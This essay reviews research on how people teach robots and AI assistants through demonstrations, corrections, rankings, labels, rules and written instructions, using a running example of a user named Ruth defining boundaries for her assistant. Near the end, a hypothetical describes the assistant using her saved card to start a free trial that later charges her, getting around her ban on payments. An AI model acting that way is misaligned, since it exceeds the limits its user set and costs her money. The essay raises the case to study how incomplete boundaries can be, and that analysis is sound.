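*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2024) presents a method that lets the person choose the type and order of feedback. She can guide a robot arm through a whole task, push it to correct part of a movement, or rank its attempts. The software makes slightly altered versions of the path she showed and trains neural networks to score her path above them. If she gave a correction, the networks also learn to score it above what the robot was doing before. A ranking teaches less, because the attempt she prefers is not necessarily better than every similar path.

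The robot can also ask the person which of two movements she prefers. To pick the movements, it trains three networks on the same feedback and looks for a pair that the networks confidently rank in different orders. She and the robot can therefore both choose the kind of feedback she gives.

Fifteen people taught a real robot arm using this method and three others. Five taught it to carry a cup close to a table, five to keep its distance from them, and five to scoop and pour. Each person gave six inputs to each method. The new method brought the robot closer to the intended behaviour than two of the others did in the cup-carrying and pouring tasks, and closer than all three in the distance task. Participants also rated it the best learner. However, two of the other methods took about 15 minutes, compared with ten for the new one, which may have influenced which method participants said they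 would use again.

The study did not test choice, however, because Mehta and Losey fixed the new method's six inputs at two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The methods it was compared with received either demonstrations alone or demonstrations and comparisons, and also used different learning algorithms, so even the benefit of mixing kinds of feedback is hard to isolate. A simulation isolated it better, showing that with six inputs in total, the same method learned more from two of each kind than from any combination of only one or two kinds. That is a good argument for designers to offer several kinds of feedback, but it does not show that people would use them in the right proportions.

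In the study, participants using two of the rival methods could have corrected part of the robot's movement after giving two demonstrations. They kept demonstrating the whole task because the robot was still far from doing what they wanted. They could see enough of what it had learned to tell that a small correction would be pointless. This small observation partly answers critics of user choice, who can fairly say that people don't know what a machine has learned. Ruth has much less information about her assistant, because she can't see its beliefs about her messages until it acts on them.

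### What the choice of channel reveals

The model in the previous section treats each piece of feedback as independent once Ruth's wishes are fixed. That works if the assistant picks the channel, but if Ruth picks it, her wishes may affect which channel she picks as well as what she says through it. Jeon and colleagues model this meta-choice in two stages. Ruth picks a channel and then a message within it, and the same choice formula covers both. The reward for picking a channel is the average value to her of what the assistant would do after the messages she might send through it. For this choice, a separate number, β₀, replaces β and measures how reliably she picks the better channel.

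Suppose the assistant is reading the text of Ruth's private messages. She has two channels, each with a single message. She can stop the assistant, or correct it to "read subject lines only". She stops it. The assistant initially gives a 50% probability to each of two explanations, that all access to her messages is unacceptable or that only reading the text is. Both give her a reason to interrupt, so the stop alone favours neither.

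She could have corrected the assistant by letting it read subject lines, and her choice to stop it instead can distinguish the two explanations. Stopping is worth 0 under both. Letting the assistant read subject lines is worth −2 if all access is unacceptable and +1 if only reading the text is unacceptable. With a β₀ of 1, the arithmetic matches the earlier example of a stop, except that her alternative is now a correction rather than doing nothing. The probability that all access is unacceptable therefore rises from 50% to 77%.

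Jeon and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. A simulated person could either stop the robot or correct its path. In one layout every correction led through lava, so stopping was better, while in the other it was better to correct the path. Software that took into account the kind of feedback the person didn't use ruled out more of the possible rewards. After a stop, it assigned a higher probability to lava being bad. After a correction, it inferred that reaching the goal mattered, since the person could have stopped the robot and had not. It also behaved better in new environments, particularly when the simulated person chose reliably between the two kinds of feedback. But the researchers had given the software the correct β₀.

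### When the choice means nothing

Ruth may have pressed stop only because it was easier than correcting the assistant. Suppose she is on a train, her phone shows a large stop button, and correcting the assistant would mean opening the app and typing. She would press the button whether or not she minded the assistant reading subject lines. Since the stop is equally likely either way, the assistant's belief that she minds should stay at 50%. If it assumes a β₀ of 1, that belief rises to 77%, and three such stops would raise it to 97%. The assistant would then be almost certain that Ruth objected to something she had never thought about, and it might stop sorting her mail.

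The same mistake can make an assistant too bold. If Ruth edits a draft because the cursor is already in it, the assistant may conclude that she was happy for it to write to that client, since she would otherwise have stopped the assistant.

The assistant could allow for effort. If the effort of typing the correction subtracts 2 from Ruth's reward, she would stop the assistant with probability 0.98 if all access is unacceptable and 0.73 if only reading the text is unacceptable. Her stop would then raise the probability that all access is unacceptable to just 57%. Jeon and colleagues mention that their model could include effort, but they did not test this. The assistant would also need to know how much effort each channel took and whether Ruth knew the correction was available.

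Jeon and colleagues simulated the effect of misjudging β₀, averaging the results over 50 sampled rewards. Their simulated people had a β₀ of 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5, while the software assumed values between 0 and 10. When people chose their channel at random but the software assumed they had chosen it for a reason, its inferences were far from what the evidence justified, and the expected loss of reward was high. When people chose at least moderately well, misjudging how well had little effect on its inferences. Jeon and colleagues conclude that if a person seems bad at choosing channels, it is safer not to assume that they chose for a reason.

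A designer who follows this advice has to find out how people choose before learning anything from their choices. Habits are a worse problem than random choices, because someone who always presses the nearest button looks consistent, and software could easily mistake that for a strong, stable preference.

### The case for each arrangement

None of these experiments compared letting people choose the kind of feedback with letting an algorithm choose it, so the arguments for each are largely theoretical.

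The machine's advantage is that it can calculate what it is unsure about. If Ruth picks, she might spend an evening labelling payments when the assistant could already have predicted every label. A well-chosen question can also give the assistant more information than it could infer from which kind of feedback she chose. In the example, her decision to stop it instead of correcting it gives 0.30 bits if β₀ is 1 and nothing if β₀ is 0. Asking her whether it may read subject lines would give 0.85 bits if she labels with a β of 3.

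But an assistant that cannot represent the idea that messages from a doctor are special will never rate a question about doctors as informative, because information gain covers only the possibilities that a machine already represents. Mehta and Losey simulated a related failure, in which a robot's list of features that might matter included its distance from the goal but not the angle of a cup. One existing method treated every correction as information about distance, even when the simulated person was trying to keep the cup upright. Mehta and Losey's own method, which had no fixed list of features, did better in this case, but the existing method did better when the robot's list included all the relevant features.

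Ruth can raise something the assistant has never considered, if she has a way to do so. If user choice improves the boundary, this seems the most likely way, because a complete boundary depends on cases missing from the machine's current list. The benefit would come from her freedom to volunteer information, which she wouldn't get from a choice between two buttons that both answer the assistant's own question.

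People may also struggle with the questions a machine chooses. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that questions that are informative for a robot can seem arbitrary and misleading to the person answering them. Ruth might see two strange emails that she would never send, and reasonably wonder what the assistant has learned about her preferences.

Ruth's other advantage is that she knows what she can express and how much effort she is willing to spend. Anand and Saisubramanian try to give the machine this information in a profile that lists how likely she is to respond in each format and how much effort each takes. An expert writes the profile, or software learns it before the questions begin. They assume that her willingness to use a format doesn't change with time or situation, because a profile that accurately captured such changes could be difficult to obtain. But Ruth may be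 glad to write a rule at her desk on Monday morning and unwilling to do more than press stop that evening.

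## What do people pick, and do robots learn better for it?

When Fitzgerald and colleagues let an algorithm choose among channels, it usually started with one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. People seem to choose differently. In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025), 18 people had seven ways to teach a robot arm minigolf, and only two completed a demonstration. The robot still did much better with this group than with 15 people who could only compare its movements.

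### Teaching a robot minigolf

None of the 33 participants had used this robot arm or its learning algorithm before. Each taught the robot for 40 rounds. In every round, it putted a ball toward a hole twice, always from the same spot, and the person then gave feedback. A putt counted as a hit only if the ball went straight in without touching the edge.

Beierling and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random. The comparison group had a heart button for each attempt and could mark either attempt, both or neither. The other group had the hearts and six more channels:

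- With guidance, they marked an attempt as an example to follow.
- With correction, they marked an attempt as one to avoid, without showing a better one.
- For a demonstration, they moved the arm through a swing by hand.
- With the exploration slider, they set how much the robot varied its next attempts.
- With the speed slider, they made its swings faster or slower.
- With fallback, they saved an attempt and could return to it later.

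The software stores an average movement and a spread around it, and makes each new attempt by varying the average at random. After feedback, it shifts the average towards the attempts with the best scores and narrows the spread a little. A heart is worth 100 points and no heart is worth −100. Guidance raises the score to 150 and correction lowers it to −150. Older scores normally lose a tenth of their influence, but they lose half after guidance. Giving a demonstration or returning to a saved attempt replaces the average and erases the earlier feedback.

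Over 80 attempts, the median number of hits was 26.5 in the group with seven channels and 5 in the group with one. The means were 25.6 and 8.3. Based on the reported effect size, a randomly picked person with seven channels would get more hits than a randomly picked person with one about 84% of the time, although with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. The first hit came after 18 attempts on average with seven channels and 35 with one, but this difference was not statistically significant. Mean satisfaction was 4.17 out of 5 with seven channels and 3.31 with one.

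The percentages of people who used each channel are all multiples of one sixteenth, and the test statistic for hits also fits a group of 16 better than a group of 18, so two people seem to be missing from these results. Their absence is unlikely to explain such a large difference in hits, but it matters more for the figures on individual channels.

### What people liked and what helped

| Channel | People who used it | Share of all uses of the extra channels | Usability score (0 to 100) | Correlation with hits |
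|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 56% | 18% | 79 | −0.03, not significant |
| Speed | 94% | 12% | 80 | 0.24 |
| Correction | 94% | 23% | 74 | −0.07 |
| Fallback | 88% saved, 50% returned | 17% saving, 4% returning | 73 | About 0, not significant |
| Exploration | 81% | 26% | 69 | −0.21 |
| Demonstration | 25% started one | 0.7% | Too few users | Too few users |

People who ranked the channels usually put guidance first or second, but its use had no measurable relationship with how often the robot hit the hole. They usually put exploration fourth or fifth, and several called it useless, yet the robot hit the hole slightly more often when people had turned exploration down. Judging by these figures alone, Ruth should not simply trust her sense of which channel is working.

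However, the correlations are weak evidence about which channels helped. People had good reason to turn exploration down once the robot was hitting the hole, so the hits may have led to the lower setting. Someone who marks an attempt as one to avoid has probably just watched the robot do badly, which could explain the slight negative correlation for correction. Guidance affects later attempts, so a comparison within the same round could miss its effect, as Beierling and colleagues note.

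The researchers could teach the task much faster, in fewer than 20 movements, by demonstrating a swing, using guidance as the club got closer to the ball, and reducing exploration only after a success. Participants had a prominent demonstration button and an explanation of what it was for, but hardly anyone gave a demonstration. Beierling and colleagues suggest that people may have found moving the arm too much effort, been intimidated by the robot, or not seen what a demonstration would add. The instructions described what each control did but not how the algorithm used it.

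This supports the worry that people choose without knowing what would teach a machine most. But people who chose badly from seven channels still got far more hits than people who had only one. Removing every channel that people used poorly might have made the robot worse.

### Why this was not a test of choosing

The larger menu let people send more information and gave them some direct control over the robot. The speed slider changed every swing at once, without any learning, and the ball needed a fast enough swing to reach the hole. People with the exploration slider could also stop the robot from experimenting once it had found a good movement. Because the researchers counted hits during teaching, this would raise the score even if the robot had learned no more about the task.

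The groups also happened to differ in education. Half of the people with seven channels had a degree, compared with 3 of the 15 in the comparison group. The higher satisfaction may also have come from watching the robot succeed rather than from having a choice.

The result is good evidence for offering people more than a pair of hearts, but it doesn't show whether choosing the channel itself helped. Testing that would require a comparison group with the same seven channels, where the designer or an algorithm decided which to use. Without one, we can't tell whether the 18 people would have done better or worse if told to begin with a demonstration.

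### Effort, preference and results

Demonstrations are unpopular in some settings but not others. In an earlier study, *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) asked 144 people recruited online to try four ways of teaching. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning photographs. They demonstrated the task, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, picked the better of two options, and, depending on their task, selected the best part of a landing or the part of a photograph that best justified a caption.

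For the spacecraft, people most liked demonstrating, which they did with four keys on a keyboard. For the photographs, where demonstrating meant typing a caption, they preferred giving a thumbs up or down and ranked demonstrating third. They ranked selecting a part last for both tasks. They found it the most frustrating and mentally demanding channel, and it took them the longest.

These results cast some doubt on the effort weights in Fitzgerald and colleagues' algorithm, which counted a demonstration as four times as much effort as a rating. Koppol and colleagues found no significant difference in the mental effort people reported for the two. They also measured effort indirectly, by timing how quickly people responded to a circle changing colour. On that measure, flying the spacecraft took more attention than rating a flight. They recorded how confident people felt in their answers but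 did not test whether a machine learned accurately from them.

More recent work found that the easiest way to teach a robot is not always the most successful. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) had eight people demonstrate three tasks to a robot arm by guiding it by hand, using a joystick and gesturing in the air. The researchers then replayed each recorded movement, usually at least three times. Everyone found hand guidance the easiest, but in the simplest task, picking up a peg and dropping it into a bowl, replays succeeded 88% of the time after hand guidance and 99% after the joystick. Hand guidance did best in the two harder tasks, touching a point with a probe and wrapping a cable. Two people preferred gestures overall, although gestures had the lowest success rate in both harder tasks.

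Some of these differences could be due to chance, since there were only eight people. Everyone had to use all three methods, and they found guiding a robot by hand easy, whereas people in the minigolf study were free to avoid it and mostly did. Having Ruth try each channel once before she chooses might therefore improve her choices, though neither study tested this.

People who do use demonstrations may also leave them until late. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), a study from VU Amsterdam, 58 people taught a simulated arm three reaching tasks. They had a limited budget to divide between demonstrations and evaluations of what the arm did, and tended to use evaluations earlier. Simulated learners have generally done better when demonstrations came first. But a person who evaluates first sees what the robot can already do, and may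 then give a better demonstration. The study also suggested that men and women might use different strategies, but its results were preliminary.

### How errors change the choice

People also change how they teach when a robot makes mistakes. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people six short videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two, the arm added the right ingredient. In the other four, it failed to grip a cup of tomatoes, poured from an empty cup, spilled onion outside the bowl, or tipped dishwasher pods into the salad.

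For each video, 32 people chose between evaluating the robot with "good" or "bad" and giving it a command such as "move to left" or "open gripper". They could give up to five pieces of feedback per video, either all evaluations or all commands, and had to mark the part of the video each one referred to.

People tended to evaluate the robot when it succeeded and instruct it after errors. The data were about 7,900 times more probable if errors affected this choice than if they did not (the Bayes factor). This probably overstates the evidence, because the test assumes independent answers and each person gave six. People also rated the robot's performance as worse in videos where they chose to instruct it, and marked a shorter part of the video when they thought the error was more severe.

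The dishwasher pods were an exception to this pattern, because people rated that error the worst but used the plain "good" or "bad" buttons more often for it than for any other. One participant explained that the problem was "more like not knowing a concept" than a matter of movement. People could use commands such as "move to left" to send the arm to a different cup, but not to tell the robot that the pods were inedible.

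This could mislead software that learns from meta-choice, the choice of channel. From the other errors, it might learn that people give instructions when something is seriously wrong and press "bad" when the problem is minor. It would then underestimate the seriousness of the one error that could poison somebody. People chose the less informative channel for that error because no option on the menu let them express their objection.

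Another 30 people typed their feedback in ordinary language. They wrote more about errors than about successes, but the length of their comments was only weakly related to how severe they thought an error was. They rated typing as more expressive than the other group rated its buttons, and the two groups' ratings of ease of use did not differ significantly. Many comments still only identified the mistake. One person wrote that dishwasher pods "do not belong in this salad". A person would immediately understand that the pods don't belong in any other food either, but software would have to infer that.

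People sometimes give no feedback at all, and this also depends on how well the robot has been doing. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and could push the arm whenever they thought it was about to go wrong. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of its 64 attempts for half of the people, and in 25% for the other half.

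People failed to correct 11.3% of the mistakes the bad robot was about to make, compared with 2.8% for the good robot. They unnecessarily corrected 2.0% of the bad robot's correct attempts and 9.8% of the good robot's. The researchers had expected people to distrust the bad robot and correct it too often. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the bad robot the benefit of the doubt and held the good one to a higher standard. Ruth might let a clumsy assistant finish a questionable email to see where it was going. If the assistant treated her silence as approval, it could learn that the email was fine.

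### Letting the person invite questions

Besides choosing a channel, people can choose when the machine may ask a question. An older experiment suggests that people like having this control and that it need not make the machine learn much worse. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon using pairs of paper shapes, which could be arranged in 552 ways. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square, whatever the size of either piece or the colour of the square. The person laid out two shapes and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking.

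Each person taught Simon in four sessions. In the first, Simon asked no questions. In the other three, it asked after every example, asked only when it estimated that the person's examples were no longer teaching it much, or waited for the person to say "do you have any questions?" People could ignore its questions.

Simon learned more accurately and from fewer examples when it could ask questions, and the three ways of timing the questions did not differ significantly. Some people disliked being bombarded with questions after every example, although one found that version "really easy because I didn't have to think". When choosing between the other two versions, two thirds preferred inviting the questions to letting Simon decide when to ask.

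The comparison has three weaknesses. Everyone taught without questions first, so practice may explain part of the later improvement. People also taught a different concept under each arrangement, and some concepts may have been easier to teach than others. And with 24 people, a modest disadvantage of letting the person control the timing could have gone unnoticed.

The questions were especially useful for helping people teach the whole concept. Without them, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, and people tended to overestimate how much Simon had learned. Simon's questions brought up combinations that some people had forgotten. But the benefit depended on people remembering to ask for questions and being willing to answer them. People answered a smaller share of the questions when they controlled the timing than when Simon asked after every example, possibly because they were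 already following their own plan.

For Ruth, a similar arrangement might be a button that asks the assistant what it is unsure about. She would decide when she had time, and the assistant would decide which case to raise. This would use both her knowledge of her own patience and the assistant's estimate of its own uncertainty.

### From minigolf to safety boundaries

Minigolf has a goal but no boundary, so the robot could miss the hole but could not do anything the person had forbidden. Its median of 26.5 hits was a great improvement on 5, but it still missed about two thirds of the time. If each miss were a payment to a stranger, Ruth would soon disconnect her bank account.

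The ball also started from the same place every time. A robot can do well under those conditions by repeating one good swing, but Ruth's assistant has to apply her boundary to invoices and clients it has never seen. Participants also saw every miss as it happened, but Ruth might not find out that the assistant had disclosed something private until a client mentioned it.

Simon's task was closer in form to learning a boundary, because the robot had to separate arrangements that fitted a concept from those that did not. Cakmak and colleagues scored it on both precision and recall combined, so it could not do well just by accepting everything. But the researchers told people exactly what a house was, so the teachers did not have to discover their own standards while teaching, as Ruth would.

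The salad videos included only one apparent safety violation, and the robot learned nothing from the feedback. Their main lesson for a designer is that people need a way to explain a boundary as well as ways to stop or correct the machine. If Ruth can stop her assistant or edit its emails, she can prevent it from telling a client about her hospital visit. She also needs a way to tell it that her health is private, or she may have to delete the same sentence from the next email.

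## Do labels, rules or written instructions filter unwanted content best?

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people built filters for online comments using labels, rules or written instructions. Written instructions caught more of the comments people wanted to remove than the other two methods did, but they also seem to have removed more comments people wanted to keep. Participants differed on which method they preferred. Filtering comments is closer to setting a safety boundary than minigolf is, because each comment is either kept or removed.

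### Three tools and a personal standard

None of the participants could program. They imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. The comments were real and came from three such videos on *The Young Turks*, a left-leaning news show. The researchers chose the comments so that an automated toxicity score would flag about half of them.

Each person first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", which set the standard for their own filters. People wanted to remove 35 of the 100 on average, but they often chose different ones. On half of the comments, at least a quarter of people disagreed with the majority, so a single filter for everyone would often have been wrong for somebody.

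Everyone then used all three tools in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- With the label tool, the person marked more comments as "keep" or "remove". A simple statistical model learned from her labels to estimate how likely she was to remove each remaining comment. It then showed her the ones it was least sure about, with estimates near 50%.
- With the rule tool, she listed words and phrases. A rule could require a match from one list or from each of two lists, and could include an exception. For example, it could remove comments that contained both an insult and the name of a political party, unless they mentioned gun rights. The tool suggested similar phrases and could catch variant spellings.
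- With the instruction tool, she described a kind of comment she wanted to remove and could add examples. A language model checked each comment against each description. She could also ask it to reword what she had written.

The rule and instruction tools showed users which comments their filter would remove and which rule or description caused each removal. The label tool did not show its predictions, because people in pilot studies had found them confusing.

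### What each tool caught

Wang and colleagues compared the filters on precision and recall, and on a score called F1 that combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both fairly high. The filter for Ruth that blocked 30 actions had a precision of 80% and a recall of 69%, which gives an F1 of 0.74. The cautious filter that blocked only 8 had perfect precision, but its F1 was 0.37 because its recall was low.

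The table shows the average differences after 15 minutes. A difference of 0.10 is ten percentage points for every measure except F1, which is a score from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Recall | Precision | F1 | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions minus labels | +0.205 | +0.074, not significant | +0.141 | −0.003, not significant |
| Instructions minus rules | +0.232 | −0.023, not significant | +0.105 | +0.001, not significant |
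| Rules minus labels | −0.027, not significant | +0.097 | +0.036, not significant | −0.004, not significant |

For someone with 35 unwanted comments, instructions would catch about seven more than labels and eight more than rules. But the share of comments judged correctly hardly differed between the methods, so if the averages held for this person, instructions would also remove seven or eight more comments that she wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake she minds more. One participant thought that missing unwanted content was far worse than losing an extra post. Another preferred to see some infuriating comments rather than end up in an echo chamber.

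F1 can't settle this because it doesn't count the acceptable comments a filter correctly keeps. For this person, a filter that removed all 100 comments would be useless but would still have an F1 of 0.52.

Instructions also worked quickly, with people reaching 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average. With rules, recall kept rising throughout the 15 minutes, and the gap between instructions and rules narrowed from 0.277 after five minutes to 0.232 at the end. Rules might have come closer with more time.

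Precision stalled or fell with both rules and instructions. People tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment because many found it harder to narrow their existing descriptions. Some struggled to get the model to distinguish a threat from an ordinary use of the word "shoot", or a mild insult from a serious attack. One person's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and she could not work out why.

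The study compared whole tools, so it can't show which kind of feedback is best in itself. The labeling tool trained a simple model, while the instruction tool used GPT-4, which had already learned a great deal about insults and threats. GPT-4 might have made much better use of the same labels.

The study also used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and the researchers sent it ten comments at a time to keep waiting times short. Today's models are far more capable, so written instructions would probably do better now. But some failures had other causes. The model received comments without the videos they referred to, so it had little chance of identifying the off-topic ones. Even a better model can't apply a distinction that the person hasn't managed to express.

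### Which tool people preferred

At the end, participants ranked the tools for real-life use. No tool ranked significantly above another, even though participants had seen how well each of their filters performed. With 37 people, the study could have missed a modest preference, but the group clearly had no strong favourite.

Participants preferred different methods depending on what they wanted to filter. People found labels easiest when they had only a vague sense of what bothered them, because they could react to a comment without explaining why. Rules suited specific topics. One participant said that if a bombing had affected her personally, she would list a few words to hide any mention of it. Instructions suited clear but general preferences, such as avoiding calls for violence, which no list of words could fully cover.

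People also differed in how much unpleasant material they were willing to read. They reviewed an average of 133 comments with the label tool, 127 with the rule tool and 53 with the instruction tool. Even so, they found labelling the least frustrating and least mentally demanding. Some preferred rules because they could see exactly why a comment disappeared.

The tools overlapped in practice. To stop the language model from interpreting a description too broadly, several people wrote instructions that looked like rules, such as a list of insults to remove. Others pasted in comments as examples, which amounted to labelling them. Four people included more than five examples. The examples didn't always work, and one participant complained that the model failed to remove a comment she had copied into her instructions.

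A text box therefore gives people some choice about how to teach. Ruth could type a general wish, a strict rule and three examples of bad emails into the same box. But the language model would interpret her rule like any other text, whereas the rule tool applied it exactly.

### Would people do better with the tool they prefer?

Wang and colleagues recommend that filtering tools let people choose between rules and instructions. Their results are a good reason to offer both, but don't show that people who choose get better filters, because everyone had to use all three tools. The paper reports each tool's average performance and how people ranked the tools, but not whether people did better with the tool they ranked first.

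Letting people choose could have reduced recall. If a third of them had picked each tool, and their choices were unrelated to how well they used it, average recall would have been about 0.15 lower than if everyone had used instructions. To make up for this, people who chose labels or rules would have needed to be unusually good with them. Some might still have been happy with the result, particularly if they cared more about keeping harmless comments than catching unwanted ones.

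The researchers recorded how people ranked the tools and how well each filter performed, so they could check whether the two were related. Even a strong relationship would be hard to interpret, because people ranked the tools after seeing their results. Someone may have preferred rules because her rules had just worked well, whereas Ruth would have to choose a tool before seeing how well it worked for her.

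The evidence for which tool suits which kind of preference also comes from what people said was easy. The study did not test whether labels produce a more accurate filter for someone with vague preferences, or whether rules do for someone with a specific topic in mind.

### Helping people write the description

Better help with writing may matter more than a choice of tools. *BYOC* (Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023) tested a system in which a person and a language model write the description together. Thirty people used it to separate important emails from unimportant ones in their own inboxes.

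Each person began by stating the purpose of the filter and describing the two kinds of email. The system then showed them ten emails, one at a time, and asked three questions about each. In the researchers' example, a user named Alice says that work emails are important and promotions are not, but doesn't mention her health. When the system shows her an email from a doctor, it asks whether health emails matter, and she answers that they do, as do all appointments. The system then predicts how she would classify the email and gives a reason. She corrects any mistakes, and the system rewrites the descriptions to include her answers and corrections.

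The researchers tested the finished descriptions on ten other emails from each person, 300 in total. People's own descriptions classified 66.7% correctly, barely better than the roughly 64% expected from calling every email unimportant, if the test emails had the same mix as the whole collection. Summarising long emails instead of cutting them off raised the figure to 71.0%, and adding the labelled examples raised it to 74.7%. The descriptions that people wrote with the model classified 90.0% correctly.

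The questions explain only part of this gain. When the researchers gave the model every example, label, explanation and answer without condensing them into a description, it classified 76.7% correctly. Turning the same material into a short description added 13 percentage points. This suggests that Ruth need not choose between labelling and instructing, because software could use her labels and answers to write an instruction for her to check.

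The 90% figure probably overstates how well the system works. People labelled the test emails after answering its questions, which may have changed their idea of what was important. The researchers worked for Bardeen, a company that sells the system, and recruited participants through direct connections. They did not report precision or recall, so it is unclear how many important emails the filter missed. It could also easily miss rare cases because it was taught with only ten emails, as Bohra and colleagues acknowledge.

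In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, a newer and much larger study, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that questions helped. They asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like to read on the social network Bluesky. About half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose and topics and the qualities they wanted in a post. The others read a short list of similar things to consider, then wrote a second description themselves.

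Of the people the model interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the old one and 23% had no preference. They disliked 22% of the posts in the new feed and 28% in the old one. The written list of considerations made no significant difference. Many people changed little in their second description, and some said they did not know what to write.

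This measures how much people liked the posts they saw, not how many good posts the filter left out, and several people complained that the interview had made their feed too narrow or repetitive. The interview also made people stricter, since those who had gone through it gave lower ratings even to the feed from their original description. Still, a designer who wants better instructions from Ruth should probably ask her about particular kinds of email instead of showing a checklist beside the text box.

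In both studies, the designer fixed the sequence and the questions came from the model. The studies are evidence for guiding people through teaching, but neither tested whether people should choose how to teach.

### Letting people steer the corrections

Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) came closer to testing that kind of choice in *Promptimizer*. Their system starts with a short description and 20 labelled comments. It classifies each comment five times and takes the majority answer. If the answers vary, the description is probably ambiguous, so the system prioritises those comments for labelling. The resulting filter has an overall description, separate lists of what to catch and what to leave alone, and a few examples.

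People can then improve the filter by picking one mistake and explaining what went wrong, reviewing a pattern the software found among many mistakes, or editing the description directly. In the first two cases, the software suggests changes and the person picks one.

In a laboratory study, 16 students revised a starting filter over three rounds, using whichever of these methods they liked. They also reviewed a version of the same filter that an automatic method had revised for three rounds using only their original labels. The automatic method looked for mistakes, prompted a language model to identify what was wrong with the instructions, tried several rewrites and kept the ones that scored best.

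All 16 participants preferred steering the improvements themselves, although they found it fairly demanding. They thought this method had improved their filters more. But when the researchers tested the filters on 100 comments that each person had labelled, the two methods performed about equally well. Some people may have noticed that the mistakes they cared about had gone, which an overall score could miss. Wang and colleagues also accept that people may have judged from a few memorable cases or been biased by the effort they had put in.

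This result gives little support to the idea that choosing how to correct a filter makes it more accurate, though the study had too few participants and test comments to rule out a modest benefit. The people who steered also gave the software new information and approved its changes, so the study did not isolate the effect of choosing a method. As with minigolf, a cleaner comparison would have let the software choose among the same options for half the people.

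Some people had clear reasons for fixing certain mistakes first. One wanted to deal with racism and xenophobia before comments that were merely mean. Others were overwhelmed by the number of mistakes and fixed the first one they saw, so software would have been wrong to treat their choice as a sign of what mattered most to them.

The researchers also built the method into a tool called Puffin, which ten YouTube creators used for three weeks. The creators made 41 filters, for purposes ranging from blocking scams to finding questions about life in a wheelchair. One creator discovered while labelling that his preferences were less clear than he had thought. Another said he would want precise control over a filter that removed comments, but would accept the easiest method for one that only collected them for him to read. Ruth might likewise want more control over an assistant that answers her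 mail than over one that only sorts it.

The field study did not measure accuracy or include a comparison group. Puffin used the same late-2023 GPT-4 model as the earlier study of three tools. None of these later studies used a newer model to repeat the comparison of labels, rules and instructions.

### What people do with several tools at once

People still use simple rules even though language models are available. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who build feeds and feed tools for Bluesky, reports that one free tool based on keywords and text patterns accounts for a sizeable percentage of all custom feeds on the platform.

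People who have several kinds of control tend to use them for different purposes. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) gave ten people three versions of a Bluesky feed, each with more controls than the last. The fullest version had buttons on each post, filters for words, authors and topics, adjustable weights, and a box for requests in ordinary language. Nobody settled on a single control. Six people set the general direction with the broader controls, then refined it with the buttons on individual posts. In the fullest version, nine people used the buttons, but only four wrote a request.

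Three people reserved filters for things they never wanted to see. In an earlier study with seven people, two of whom also took part in this one, Goyal and colleagues found a similar division, with people using filters to express certainty and weights to express degree. People made this distinction between a hard constraint and a penalty unprompted. If Ruth chose a filter when she could have lowered a weight, her assistant would have some reason to think she meant "never".

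Four of the ten participants found a version with fewer controls more demanding than one with more, often because they couldn't tell whether it had interpreted their input correctly. The researchers did not measure whether any version produced a more accurate feed. Most participants also worked or studied in science or technology, so they may have been unusually comfortable with the controls.

In the simplest version, a quick reaction can teach the wrong boundary. One person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language she could not read, and the system inferred that she disliked art and design. The fullest version attached topic and keyword labels to each post, so people could select the part they were reacting to. Similarly, when Ruth deletes a sentence about the hospital, her assistant could let her mark whether the problem was the subject, the recipient or the wording.

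## Which unacceptable cases do people leave out?

Wang and colleagues tested their comment filters only on comments from three videos about gun control, so the test could not show how a filter would treat kinds of comments that didn't appear on those videos. Researchers can measure accuracy with just a set of cases that the person has judged, but no test set can fully measure completeness, because it also depends on cases nobody has collected.

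Even a random sample can miss rare cases. Suppose one in a hundred of the assistant's actions would disclose something private about Ruth. A random sample of 100 actions has a 37% chance of including no disclosures. If only one in a thousand would, the chance is 90%, and Ruth would have to review about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Researchers can add rare cases on purpose, but only of kinds they have thought of.

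People sometimes leave out an unacceptable case because they never think of it. Other times, they name something they object to but overlook one of the ways it could happen. A better format for writing rules can help only with the second kind of omission.

### A free trial

Suppose Ruth forbids the assistant to send money, then asks it to turn a scanned contract into an editable document. The assistant signs up for a 14-day free trial of a conversion program, using the card saved in her browser, and finishes the job. When the trial ends, the company charges her for a year's subscription. Ruth thought she had ruled this out, but whether she had depends on how she taught the assistant the boundary.

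| How Ruth taught it | What happens with the trial |
|---|---|
| A rule that blocks payments | The sign-up goes through because it isn't a payment. The company makes the later charge, so the assistant does nothing that the rule could block. |
| Labels on earlier actions | The filter may catch the trial if she labelled something similar. If the example said only "signed up for a free trial", she may have labelled it acceptable. |
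| A stop button | She can stop the sign-up if she is watching and notices the renewal terms. When the charge arrives, there is nothing left to stop. |
| A correction | She can cancel the subscription afterwards, which may prevent the next one. |
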